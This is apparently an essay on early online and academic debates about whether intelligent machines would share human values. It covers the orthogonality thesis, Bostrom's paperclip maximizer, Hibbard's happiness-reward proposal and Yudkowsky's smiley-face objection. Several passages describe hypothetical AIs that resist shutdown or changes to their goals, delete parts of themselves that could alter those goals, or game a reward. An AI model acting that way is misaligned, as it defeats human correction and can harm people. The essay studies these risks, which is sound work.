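He also explained how a programmer would use Externalism. Instead of giving an AI the utilitarian goal of happiness, which nobody has justified, the programmer could start it with every goal at zero and let it reason its way up. In September 2000 Finney argued that a system that "chooses its own goals" is close to a contradiction, because choosing requires ranking the options, and a ranking already amounts to a set of goals. An AI with every goal at zero would have no reason to search for moral truth instead of sitting still. Yudkowsky agreed that programmers would have to direct an early AI. He replied to the rest, "Then there's no problem, is there?" and did not defend starting with every goal at zero.

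### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

Finney's objection was part of a thread that had started with this question a few weeks after SIAI's founding. A member who posted as Zero Powers imagined himself as the AI and thought he would feel exploited if far lesser minds asked for help with their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky answered that Zero Powers would feel this way because he was an evolved human. A poster called xgl added that self-interest is also an evolved adaptation. Michael Lorrey expected an AI to learn how markets work and to help people in return for processing power and autonomy. Yudkowsky asked where its desire for autonomy would come from.

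This reply answers the fear of a resentful machine, but it applies equally to the hope of a wise one. Like resentment, caring about moral truth is something humans do, and a programmer cannot assume that it comes with intelligence. Yudkowsky had not yet applied the point to his own view, in which Friendliness was still only a fallback. On 6 September he still argued that if there was an objective morality, the AI would discard its programmers' initial suggestions anyway. If there was none, he argued, the AI's questions about the purpose of existence would have no answers, so asking them would do no harm.

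Jon Reeves asked, conversely, why an AI would want to be unfriendly, since exterminating billions of people would take considerable time and energy. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no motive for extermination as such, but said it might see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and use them "for spare parts". Such indifference is easier to explain than hostility, because a programmer only has to leave something out to produce it.

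By late September Yudkowsky was complaining that nobody in the thread distinguished supergoals from subgoals. A supergoal is what a system ultimately aims at, and a subgoal is a means to it. When Eugene Leitl predicted that a self-improving AI would spread and diversify, Yudkowsky asked which supergoal would make that a good subgoal.

In May 2002, Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that nobody can use moral arguments to create a Friendly AI unless the AI already listens to moral arguments. Bostrom had told him much the same in 1998.

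### Where could a machine's values come from?

If intelligence does not supply the right values, someone has to put them in, and they have to last while the machine rewrites itself. Goertzel (2002) addressed both problems in an essay that month, drawing on discussions on SL4. He distinguished basic values, such as valuing human life, from derived ones, such as a rule about capital punishment. Human cultures share many basic values but derive very different rules from them. Since creatures with the same biology disagree this much, he thought it foolish to expect an AGI to arrive at our morality by itself.

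Goertzel believed that minds naturally settle into a structure he called a "dual network", in which more abstract concepts control more concrete ones. He thought values would last best if they followed the same pattern. Yudkowsky's design put friendliness to humans at the top, with everything else serving it. Goertzel thought this value was too concrete for a position that called for an abstract one, and that self-modification was practically certain to overturn it.

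Goertzel proposed to sort the values by how easily a programmer could build them in. The easy ones included creating new patterns, keeping a diverse set of them and preserving old ones that had proved valuable, because a program can measure these mathematically. His system, Novamente, had a component that served as pleasure and responded to them. Valuing life and the happiness of others was hard, because a young AI has no concept of either. Teachers would have to reward it repeatedly in the presence of living things and happy people until it learned to value them. Goertzel's team also learned from practice that its early prototypes needed a built-in goal of keeping themselves healthy, so that they would avoid using up all the available memory from the start.

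This plan is weak because the values Goertzel expected to last are the ones that do least for people. A machine could create and preserve endless patterns in a universe with no humans. Goertzel admitted that the hard values had only "a prayer of survival" and described all of this as speculation. He also called his dual network a hypothesis, so it gives limited support to the claim that Friendliness would collapse.

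A year later two members of SL4 argued about whether a mind could work out its values for itself. Hibbard had criticised SIAI's guidelines for trying to control an AI's thinking instead of specifying its values. On 14 May 2003 Durant Schoon replied that an AI should understand why it has its values, so that it could reconstruct them from basic principles and information about humans if someone tampered with them or the world changed. He thought this safer than having a programmer fix the values permanently.

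Hibbard answered two days later that this "sounds good" but would not work, because values can only come from other values. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand value systems deeply and have an accurate model of the world, including each system's effects on the minds that held it. But it would need base values to compare those effects and prefer one system to another. Schoon was already using values when he spoke of keeping the "right" ones. Hibbard gave the example of a baby, whose love for its mother grows out of simple values about warmth, milk and touch. Learning elaborates these values, but the baby has to start with them.

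Hibbard had the better argument, and it counts against Externalism too. If values can come only from other values, an AI that starts with none cannot reason its way to any. Schoon's proposal is still partly useful, because an AI that already cared about what humans value could use information about humans to correct its more specific values, which would be safer than giving it a fixed list. But it could not come to care in the first place that way. Hibbard's choice of human happiness as the base value started a longer dispute about what a machine would do with such a goal.

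### The paperclip machine

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contains the best-known illustration of the gap between intelligence and goodness. Bostrom conceded to the optimists that, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence would do it better than people. It could also estimate what people would think after deliberating for a very long time. But its designers would choose its original motives, and it could be good at ethics without caring about it.

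Bostrom's example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to stop anyone who might switch it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. It could also use the atoms in people's bodies. It may understand that people object, and even that they are right to object, but neither fact bears on its goal. In the example, it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

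A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would also resist any attempt to change that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. Bostrom used the same reasoning to argue that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. This conflicts with Goertzel's prediction of upheaval, but Bostrom limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal. He conceded that it need not apply to humans, whose drives compete and change. Goertzel expected an AGI to be a self-organising system that might reinterpret its own rules, so which of them was right depends on the kind of machine people build.

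People still dispute who invented the paperclip example. The earliest known public mention is a passing reference to endless paperclips in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, but such papers are usually written months in advance, so the dates don't settle who came first. Yudkowsky believes he wrote a still earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom's paper, but an editor of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* later changed the credit to conversations between the two men. A further revision on the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research, credited Yudkowsky.

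The idea is older than the paperclip example. In 1998 Bostrom wrote of a mind that wanted to turn the universe into park benches. In November 1999 Yudkowsky worried that an AI built directly on his moral logic would be "too crystalline" and might do something as dumb as converting the universe into regular polyhedra.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from it. In Bostrom's paper, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal workings settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. More careful instructions might prevent Bostrom's disaster but would do little to prevent Yudkowsky's.

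In a recent essay, Venkat Arun questions how bleak the result of a machine's relentless paperclip production would be. He suggests that exploration, cooperation, conflict and perhaps even culture might arise as side effects. He accepts that such a machine would be catastrophic for humanity, so his point concerns only what might come after people.

### The orthogonality thesis and the moral realists

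Nine years later, in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the example into a general claim, which he called the orthogonality thesis. It states that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes stand at right angles and a point can move along one without moving along the other. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed some exceptions. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals.

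Bostrom drew support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral fact and still want only paperclips. But Bostrom did not want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he argued that it could hold even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves. A strong enough standing desire might override those beliefs, or a machine might be highly intelligent without having them. A very alien system might also have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that his answers to critics rely heavily on the possibility of final goals that are overwhelming and stable.

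A moral realist may think that anyone who fully understands the moral facts must act on them. Bostrom replied with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man might still plan superbly. Similarly, Bostrom argued, a machine could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty a full understanding of morality requires.

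The realist can object that Bostrom's argument depends on reducing intelligence to planning. His 2003 paper had counted "general wisdom" among the things that a superintelligence does far better than people, and a machine that surpassed humans at moral philosophy would presumably be able to grasp whatever moral facts there are. The objection is fair for superintelligence in the 2003 sense, but it offers less reassurance about safety, since a machine could be dangerous because it plans well, whether or not it is wise.

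Bostrom's thesis is easy to overstate. He had taken care to make it compatible with moral internalism, but the version that Yudkowsky put to the economist Bryan Caplan included the statement "moral internalism is false". Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", found the other statements too full of jargon to judge, and wrongly assumed that they all meant roughly the same.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goals could exist, both as impractical theoretical designs and as physically possible machines. He wanted philosophers who expect a clever AI to work out morality to argue for that view rather than assume it.

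Some optimists reply that the minds people will build matter more than the minds that are possible. Engineers want machines that weigh evidence and revise their beliefs in response to good arguments. If good arguments can establish moral truths, such machines might accept those truths. This is the most promising form of the optimists' case, and the orthogonality thesis does not refute it, because Bostrom claimed only that a combination of intelligence and goal is possible, not that it is likely. But arguments could change a machine's beliefs without changing its goals, so optimists still have to show that accepting a moral truth would change the machine's goals.

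An engineer relying on this would need to be very confident in it. Someone who is 90% sure of each of Yudkowsky's three premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73% sure that all three hold (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

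## Can a machine be an intelligent agent, or a moral one?

A moral argument can change a machine's goals only if the machine has goals and can follow an argument. Many people outside the lists doubted that a computer could do either. Replies on the lists often failed to distinguish four questions: whether a machine can be intelligent, whether it can pursue goals of its own, whether anyone can hold it responsible for what it does, and whether anyone can wrong it.

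A machine can be an intelligent agent without being a moral one. Philosophers use "moral agent" for a being that can act on moral reasons and answer for what it does, and "moral patient" for a being whose interests count morally. A mouse pursues goals, and a person can wrong it by hurting it for fun, but nobody holds it morally responsible for its actions, so it is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better chess than its programmers, but IBM did not wrong it by retiring it. Whether AI could end humanity depends on its abilities and goals, so a machine could do so without being a moral agent or a moral patient.

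### What counts as intelligence?

In October 2002 Goertzel sent SL4 a summary of Bill Hibbard's new book. According to the summary, nobody can program intelligent behaviour, and machines will have to acquire it by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and penalties instead of explicit rules. James Rogers called this nonsensical. He argued that a system has to be intelligent before it can learn anything, and that people can program intelligent behaviour. Hibbard replied that he had been describing how machines learn intelligent behaviours, not intelligence itself. He admitted that saying such behaviours "cannot" be programmed was perhaps too absolute.

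The argument resumed in December in a thread called "FAI and SSSM". SSSM stands for the Standard Social Science Model, a label for the view that culture explains most of human psychology, which Yudkowsky accused Hibbard of relying on. Hibbard built his theory on the temporal credit assignment problem. For example, a chess player who wins after forty moves has to work out which moves contributed to the win. Hibbard argued that a learner needs a model of the world that it can run forwards and backwards to solve this problem reliably, and that planning and reasoning about goals would then develop from reinforcement learning.

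The next day Hibbard sketched how brains might have evolved. Nerves first connected senses directly to actions. Animals then began to learn from results, using simple values such as "eating is good", and later to imagine events that were not happening. Planning and models of other animals' minds came last. In chess, he added, a beginner may consider as many alternatives as a master, but the master plans in larger units, which earlier planning and practice have turned into habits.

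Yudkowsky thought reinforcement learning depended on Bayesian reasoning, in which a system revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence. A planner of this kind needs no separate machinery for pain. If it burns its hand, it learns that stoves are hot and avoids them because burns interfere with its goals. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that Bayesian reasoning matters but cannot produce intelligence without sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky answered that "non-Bayesian reasoning" was like a perpetual motion machine, and that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning.

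Hibbard and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different things. Bayes's rule specifies what a system should believe, and a system with only beliefs has no reason to act. Hibbard was right about that, but Yudkowsky's designs also had explicit goals, so the rule was only part of his theory.

The two theories led to different predictions about a machine that can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky argued that a simple reinforcement system would freeze its goals as soon as it could. Suppose a system has learned from people's smiles to tell jokes, and now judges every plan by how many jokes it leads to. The part that responds to smiles might later teach it a different goal. The system, like Bostrom's paperclip machine, resists any change of goal, so it deletes that part. Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning is fundamental to how brains work, not an optional module, and that a system would avoid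 changes that harmed its values, much as a sane mother would not alter her brain to stop loving her children. Yudkowsky's prediction follows if the system's goal is jokes, but if its goal is smiles, it has a reason to keep learning what produces them.

Later systems partly support Hibbard's theory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, searches ahead for good moves, trains a neural network to pick such moves without searching, and then searches again with the improved network. This is close to his description of the chess master. Large language models fit his theory less well, because they learn mostly by predicting text, and reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards.

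One can also define intelligence by what it achieves, regardless of what produces it. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, or they could have played as well themselves, but they could predict that its moves would tend to steer the game towards a win. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) call this ability "optimization power", the capacity to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. They suggested replacing "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer" because the word "intelligence" suggests traits that don't follow from being good at achieving goals. In surveys, people associate intelligence with being careful, reliable and honest, and Chinese respondents tend to add modesty.

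Both sides claimed support from the same researchers. Muehlhauser and Helm took their informal definition from Shane Legg, but Legg's formula measures performance on reinforcement learning problems, which they considered only a preliminary step. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) had already cited Legg and Marcus Hutter as fellow users of reinforcement learning. By then, Hibbard was arguing with Yudkowsky over whether an AI would confuse smiling faces with pictures of them, and he described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. This was a much weaker claim than his 2002 one, and he pointed out that Yudkowsky made the same separation.

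Yudkowsky complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein. They picture a brilliant professor with little money or power and conclude that intelligence is no match for a gun. He wanted them to compare humans with mice instead. Social skill, strategy and persuasion also happen in the brain, and guns exist because humans were intelligent enough to invent them. This is a good reason not to picture a superintelligence as a chess program with a larger memory, but it does not show how much power a given gain in intelligence would bring.

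### The doubts of Searle and Penrose

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made a well-known argument that no program could have a mind like ours. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules for matching symbols and passes out sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

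The physicist Roger Penrose started from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so cannot be following the rules of that system or any other. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, describes the conclusion as the claim that human thought is uncomputable. Chalmers finds a second argument in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* more interesting, and says it has been widely ignored.

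The Extropians took little of this seriously. In November 1997 a member of the list wrote that Penrose had no compelling reason to think differently about the brain, only possibilities that nobody could rule out, such as delicate quantum states surviving in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, or in water near surfaces. The member thought the idea would get little attention if the arguments from Gödel and Searle were not "surprisingly well accepted". Five years later, Hibbard mentioned the Chinese Room only to say that programming intelligent behaviour by hand was almost as absurd.

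The Gödel argument has a gap that justifies some of this impatience. To know that Gödel's statement is true, the mathematician must know that the system is consistent, and nobody can be sure that human reasoning is consistent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5* that if people approach mathematical truth with the same unreliable faculties they use for doing the laundry, we should allow computers to be fallible too, which removes the supposed difference between humans and machines.

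Searle's argument is harder to dismiss, but it does not affect the danger. A program in his Chinese room could plan a war, and the plan would do the same harm whether or not anything in the room understood it. Muehlhauser and Helm likewise write that their superoptimizer need not be sentient or understand anything in Searle's sense, as long as it is very good at achieving its goals.

### Why people expect machines to have human feelings

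Anthropomorphism means expecting human traits in things that are not human. Yudkowsky (2006) described it in detail in his draft chapter on AI for the book on global catastrophes. The finished chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, came out in 2008.

His explanation begins with evolution. If a complicated adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them independently, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten (0.5^10), so natural selection will rarely favour the full set. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in a species already has most of the parts. This is why people everywhere share the same basic emotions and the facial expressions that go with them. The only other powerful intelligences our ancestors met were human, so they could predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's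 place. People still do this with machines, and so they expect an AI to resent its work, rebel against its makers or care about them.

Yudkowsky cited an experiment that the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil published in 1996. Their subjects said firmly that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. They then read stories in which, for instance, God saves people from drowning. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to describe God as being in one place and doing one task at a time. Another group read the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors and effectors covered "every square centimeter of the earth". This group made the same mistake, though significantly less often.

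The experiment supports a narrower claim than Yudkowsky needed. It showed that people imagine a powerful computer with human limits, even when they have just read that it does not have them. But stories describe events one after another, which probably encourages readers to imagine them in sequence. The experiment also did not test what people thought the computer wanted, so it cannot show that they expect machines to feel resentment or love.

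Yudkowsky takes an example from old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artist presumably never asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. If challenged, he might reply that advanced aliens would notice that women have softer skin and re-engineer themselves to like it. But this repeats the mistake, since an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin. Long arguments about what an AI would conclude can hide human assumptions in the same way.

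Yudkowsky described a map of all possible minds, on which humans occupy a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for all biological life. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. In a 2008 blog post, he noted that a trillion bits can specify about 2^(1 trillion) different designs, so any claim about all such minds has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one has some property has that many chances to be true. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Bostrom, therefore recommends answering the question of whether AIs will be good or evil with "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?"

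In the chapter, Yudkowsky also warned against inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but we can't conclude that it will unless it also wants to. He applied this "giant cheesecake fallacy" to hopes as well as fears. An AI may be able to cure every disease or wipe out humanity and have no reason to do either. Bostrom's paperclip example avoids the fallacy because he gives the machine a motive for removing people.

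Yudkowsky's map of minds faces the same objection as the orthogonality thesis, that the minds people will build matter more than the possible ones. Companies train today's language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models often sound human. Imagining what a person would say is therefore a better guide to a chatbot's next sentence than the map would suggest. It may be a poor guide to how the chatbot behaves in situations its training did not cover, because a system can reproduce human speech without sharing the motives behind it.

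### Is it as bad to think of AI as a mere machine?

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat an AI as if it must behave like a stereotypical machine. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls this "mechanomorphism". Its main example is Kasparov, who in 1989 called it ridiculous that a computer might become world chess champion, because a machine would always remain a tool and would lack intuition and imagination.

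In February 1996, in the first game of Garry Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, the computer gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage. Kasparov called it "a wonderful and extremely human move" and lost the game. He won the match by giving the computer no clear target to calculate towards, and concluded that he could stay ahead of computers for a few more years. He lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and only a fairly simple way of judging positions, but it searched so many of them that its moves reflected their long-term consequences. It probably lacked human intuition, as Kasparov thought, but he was wrong to think it needed intuition to win.

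The supplement also applies its warning to people who agree that AI is dangerous. Some of them imagine an AI that destroys humanity by carrying on with a task, never realising that its makers wanted something else. A system good enough at prediction would realise this but could carry on anyway, like Bostrom's paperclip machine.

In judgments of capability, the mechanical error seems at least as serious as the anthropomorphic one. Someone who expects an AI to be lonely will misread its motives, but someone who believes that no machine can plan, persuade or invent will see no need for precautions. The mechanical error also leads to predictions that keep failing. Until about 2020, for example, some people still said that no computer could draw pictures that people would mistake for human art.

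In December 2002, Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed on SL4 even about the word "machine". Yudkowsky objected that something millions of times more intelligent than a person would share none of the traits people expect of machines. Hibbard answered that he meant an artefact built by humans. Yudkowsky asked whether that still described the distant descendant of a mind that had kept building its own successors. He preferred "mind" or "entity", though he granted that both might be wrong. Hibbard's book used both "machines" and "gods". None of these words is neutral, and "mind" invites the error that Yudkowsky warned about four years later.

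### Tool or agent?

A machine may be highly intelligent and still do nothing until somebody uses it. In his 2003 paper on ethical issues, Bostrom granted that people might build specialised superintelligences that think only about a limited set of problems. But he thought a general one could take the initiative and make its own plans, so it would be more accurate to call it an autonomous agent than a tool. In May of that year Yudkowsky also rejected the view that AIs are "just very powerful tools" that amplify their users' short-term goals. He feared that people who held this view would fight over who gives the orders, then build a system that did not do what they thought they had told it to.

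Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in May 2012, in a LessWrong post about why he would not recommend donations to SIAI. He described two programs that both use the available data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. One, the agent, then carries out that action. The other, the tool, shows the user the action, its likely results and other actions that would also score well. Google Maps works like the tool, finding the fastest route but not driving the car. Karnofsky thought that most software was of this kind, and that SIAI had neglected the possibility that a very general AI could be too.

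Yudkowsky replied the following month. He argued that a driver can check a route at a glance because everyone understands what a route is and what makes one good, but no one can read all the consequences of a plan with thousands of steps for curing a disease. The program has to choose which consequences to show, and it can only choose well if it can identify the ones people would care about. Summarizing the plan therefore raises much of the problem of Friendly AI again. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that companies that insist on tools will also tend to lose to those that build agents, because a system that acts for itself is faster than one that waits for approval and can learn more by choosing its own experiments.

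Today's AI agents suggest that both sides were partly right. A language model that answers questions in a chat window is close to Karnofsky's tool, and it is far more general than his critics expected a tool to be. But a fairly short program can turn it into an agent by carrying out the commands the model generates, feeding back the results and prompting it for the next step. Companies now sell such agents widely because many customers want software that does the work instead of describing how to do it. The agents choose intermediate steps that nobody listed for them, which fits Bostrom's description of independent planning. This does not show that they have ultimate goals of their own, since most of them start from a task a person gave them.

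### Who answers for what a machine does?

People trying to build AI in the 1990s had to think about how it would behave as well as how to program it. A message to the Extropians list in October 2000 describes the internal discussion group at Webmind Inc., Goertzel's company, where long threads about the morality of the company's software ran alongside bug reports and new employees' questions about Java.

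In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), the engineer J. Storrs Hall observed that machines had always changed how easily people could do things, but not who was responsible for doing them. People had been the only moral agents, and nobody thought they had duties to their machines or that the machines had duties to them. Hall expected both to change. He also thought machines would soon be more capable than humans, so humans should teach them what the strong owe to the weak.

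In a December 2006 lecture with the same title, Hall said that existing "artificial intelligence" was artificial skill that humans had programmed, so for now the responsible moral agent was the programmer. He said a true AI would have self-interest and its own motive to improve its ideas. This assumes that self-interest comes with intelligence, the kind of inference Yudkowsky had just warned against. Muehlhauser and Helm found the same kind of inference in Hall's 2007 book, which supported the hope for moral machines with the fact that criminality in humans is "strongly and negatively correlated with IQ". A machine need not share whatever explains that correlation in people.

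The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders tried to settle the matter without asking what goes on inside a machine. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) they called a system an agent if it meets three conditions:

- It is interactive, so that it and its environment can act on each other.
- It is autonomous, so that it can change its state without an outside prompt.
- It is adaptable, so that experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

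Floridi and Sanders considered an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A spam filter that learns from corrections could qualify if it can do somebody enough harm. They accepted this kind of result because they separated accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable if it is the source of a harm, but responsible only if it also has the intentions and understanding that make praise or blame appropriate. They proposed that people respond to a harmful program by modifying it, disconnecting it from the network or deleting it without a backup.

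The obvious objection is that this leaves out most of what people mean by a moral agent. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems matter morally because they carry the intentions of their designers and users, but that they have no intentions of their own. Kenneth Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that each of the usual conditions for properly holding a system accountable presupposes consciousness. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good*, requires adaptive learning, empathy in action, an orientation towards the good and a physical body, which would exclude any program without a body, however well it reasoned.

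The three conditions are useful for deciding which systems need watching, but calling such a system a moral agent can do harm. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that officials already hide behind procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody takes the blame, and that an expert system could protect them even better. A person who can overrule the system may prefer not to, because they would be blamed for a bad override but could blame the software for a bad recommendation. Floridi and Sanders could reply that an accountable program does not excuse its makers. That is true in their terminology, but a company's lawyers might easily blur the distinction.

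### Can anyone wrong a machine?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also discuss what people might owe to machines. They use the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition of moral status, which says that a being has it if the being counts in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are right or wrong for its own sake. A rock has no moral status. They name two properties that people commonly think confer it: sentience, the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain, and sapience, a set of higher abilities, such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. By these criteria, a sentient program without language would have moral status much like a mouse's, and one that also had the sapience of a normal adult would have the same status as a human being.

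"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" adds two principles. Under the first, substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The paper argues that denying this would be like racism, because silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour. Under the second, ontogeny non-discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status however they came to exist. People already accept this for children born through fertility treatment, and even opponents of human cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. A creator may still have special duties to a machine it made, just as parents have special duties to their own child.

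Searle could accept both principles without changing his mind about computers, because each applies only to beings with the same conscious experience, and he denied that running a program could produce any. The principles rule out one bad reason for ignoring a machine's interests, but they do not show whether it has any. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that substrate non-discrimination does not imply that a computer could be conscious.

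Even a clearly conscious machine would raise questions that no human case has settled. If a scanned human mind ran on a computer a thousand times faster than a brain, a four-year prison sentence would feel like four thousand years if measured in outside time, but would end in about a day and a half if measured in the time the prisoner experiences. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose counting experienced time wherever the length of an experience matters morally, though they do not argue for it. Copying causes a different problem. Many societies let people decide how many children to have and also support children whose parents cannot. If a mind that can copy itself within minutes had the same freedom to reproduce, its copies could exhaust that support.

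The hardest problem is that behaviour is weaker evidence of experience in a machine than in a person. People who see someone cry out in pain rarely doubt the pain is real, partly because that person has a brain like theirs. An AI may behave the same way for different reasons. A language model, for instance, has learned from a vast number of human descriptions of pain, so it could produce a convincing one whether or not it feels anything.

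## Would a superintelligence do what its makers meant?

Hibbard's plan for safe AI depended on machines reading people's feelings from their behaviour. Yudkowsky thought carrying out the plan would destroy the world. For eleven days in June 2006, the two men argued on SL4 about what a machine ends up aiming at when people train it with examples of what they want.

The exchange began on 4 June, when Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, asked SL4 and several other lists to look for gross mistakes in his two chapters for the book on global catastrophes. He recommended reading the chapter on biases first. The chapter on AI was to replace *Creating Friendly AI* as the standard introduction to the subject. Hibbard complained the next day that the AI chapter used an article of his as an example of technical failure.

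### The proposal and the objection

The article, Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, was a column in the periodical *Computer Graphics*. It rejected the idea of controlling machines by rules such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. Laws are always ambiguous, and Hibbard was uneasy at the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give the machine the right values instead, in three steps:

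1. Engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language.
2. They hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine as its reward, which is positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy.
3. The intelligent machine learns to predict how happy people will be and treats those predictions as rewards too.

Hibbard's first step is supervised learning, in which people label examples and a machine learns to label new ones. The second is reinforcement learning. He called the intended result "unconditional love for all humans". One failure he foresaw was that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, because that would raise the average. He preferred a machine modelled on a mother, who values each child and gives most attention where it is needed. He also thought it very dangerous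 to give the machine any values in its own interest.

In his draft, Yudkowsky quoted the central part of the proposal and stopped just before these cautions. He then asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The cautions would not have answered his question, because they concern how to add up happiness, and he was asking what the machine would count as happiness.

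Suppose the hard-wired recogniser awards one point for every smile it detects. Making people happy is slow, and there are only about eight billion faces. If the recogniser also responds to pictures of smiles a thousandth of a millimetre across, a cubic metre could hold 10^18 of them, more than a hundred million for every person alive. A machine that can make such pictures will score far higher by making them than by helping people, and it can use the matter in people's bodies as raw material. The result resembles Bostrom's paperclip example, but here the machine makes something that nobody asked for.

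### The tank story

Yudkowsky used a well-known story to show how such a flaw could escape notice. The US Army wanted a neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 200 photographs of forest, half of them with tanks, and trained the network on 100. It then labelled the other 100 correctly. But when the Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs, the network did no better than guessing. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

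This probably never happened. In a footnote to the published chapter, Yudkowsky concedes that the story may be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report. Gwern Branwen later collected many versions of it in an essay, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions differ on whose tanks they were and what the network had learned, and none can be traced to a documented experiment. The story illustrates a possible error but is not evidence that the error occurs. Later experiments that anyone can check provided better evidence.

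### Is it only a failure of intelligence?

In his first reply, on 5 June, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of neural network. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than a person could, so pictures of smiley faces would not fool it. He also said he had given up hard-wiring in a 2004 paper.

The next day Yudkowsky began by explaining why he had singled out Hibbard when many others had made similar mistakes. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and he thought it unfair to hold emails written in half an hour to the standard of a published paper. Hibbard had published the idea in what Yudkowsky called a peer-reviewed AI journal, though the piece was a column in a graphics periodical. Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote linking to any response.

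Yudkowsky then argued that the fault lay in supervised learning generally. Hibbard could say he would use a different algorithm, but he had not shown one that avoided the problem. Yudkowsky also thought Hibbard was picturing the AI as a sensible assistant who reads its instructions, notices the mistake and hands them back. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote. If the faulty recogniser determines the machine's goals, the machine has no separate, wiser part that could overrule it.

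He added that a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, so its trainers never get the chance to mark that as wrong. Once it can, their frowns will not stop it, because the vast number of smiling faces will outweigh them.

On 7 June Hibbard replied by asking Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must lead to a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He argued that the tank network had failed at intelligence, and that a machine unable to do its job posed no threat. He later summed up this half of his argument as "If it isn't intelligent, it isn't a threat." The smiley-face machine, he objected, was supposed to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a person. In the reply he put on his website, he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

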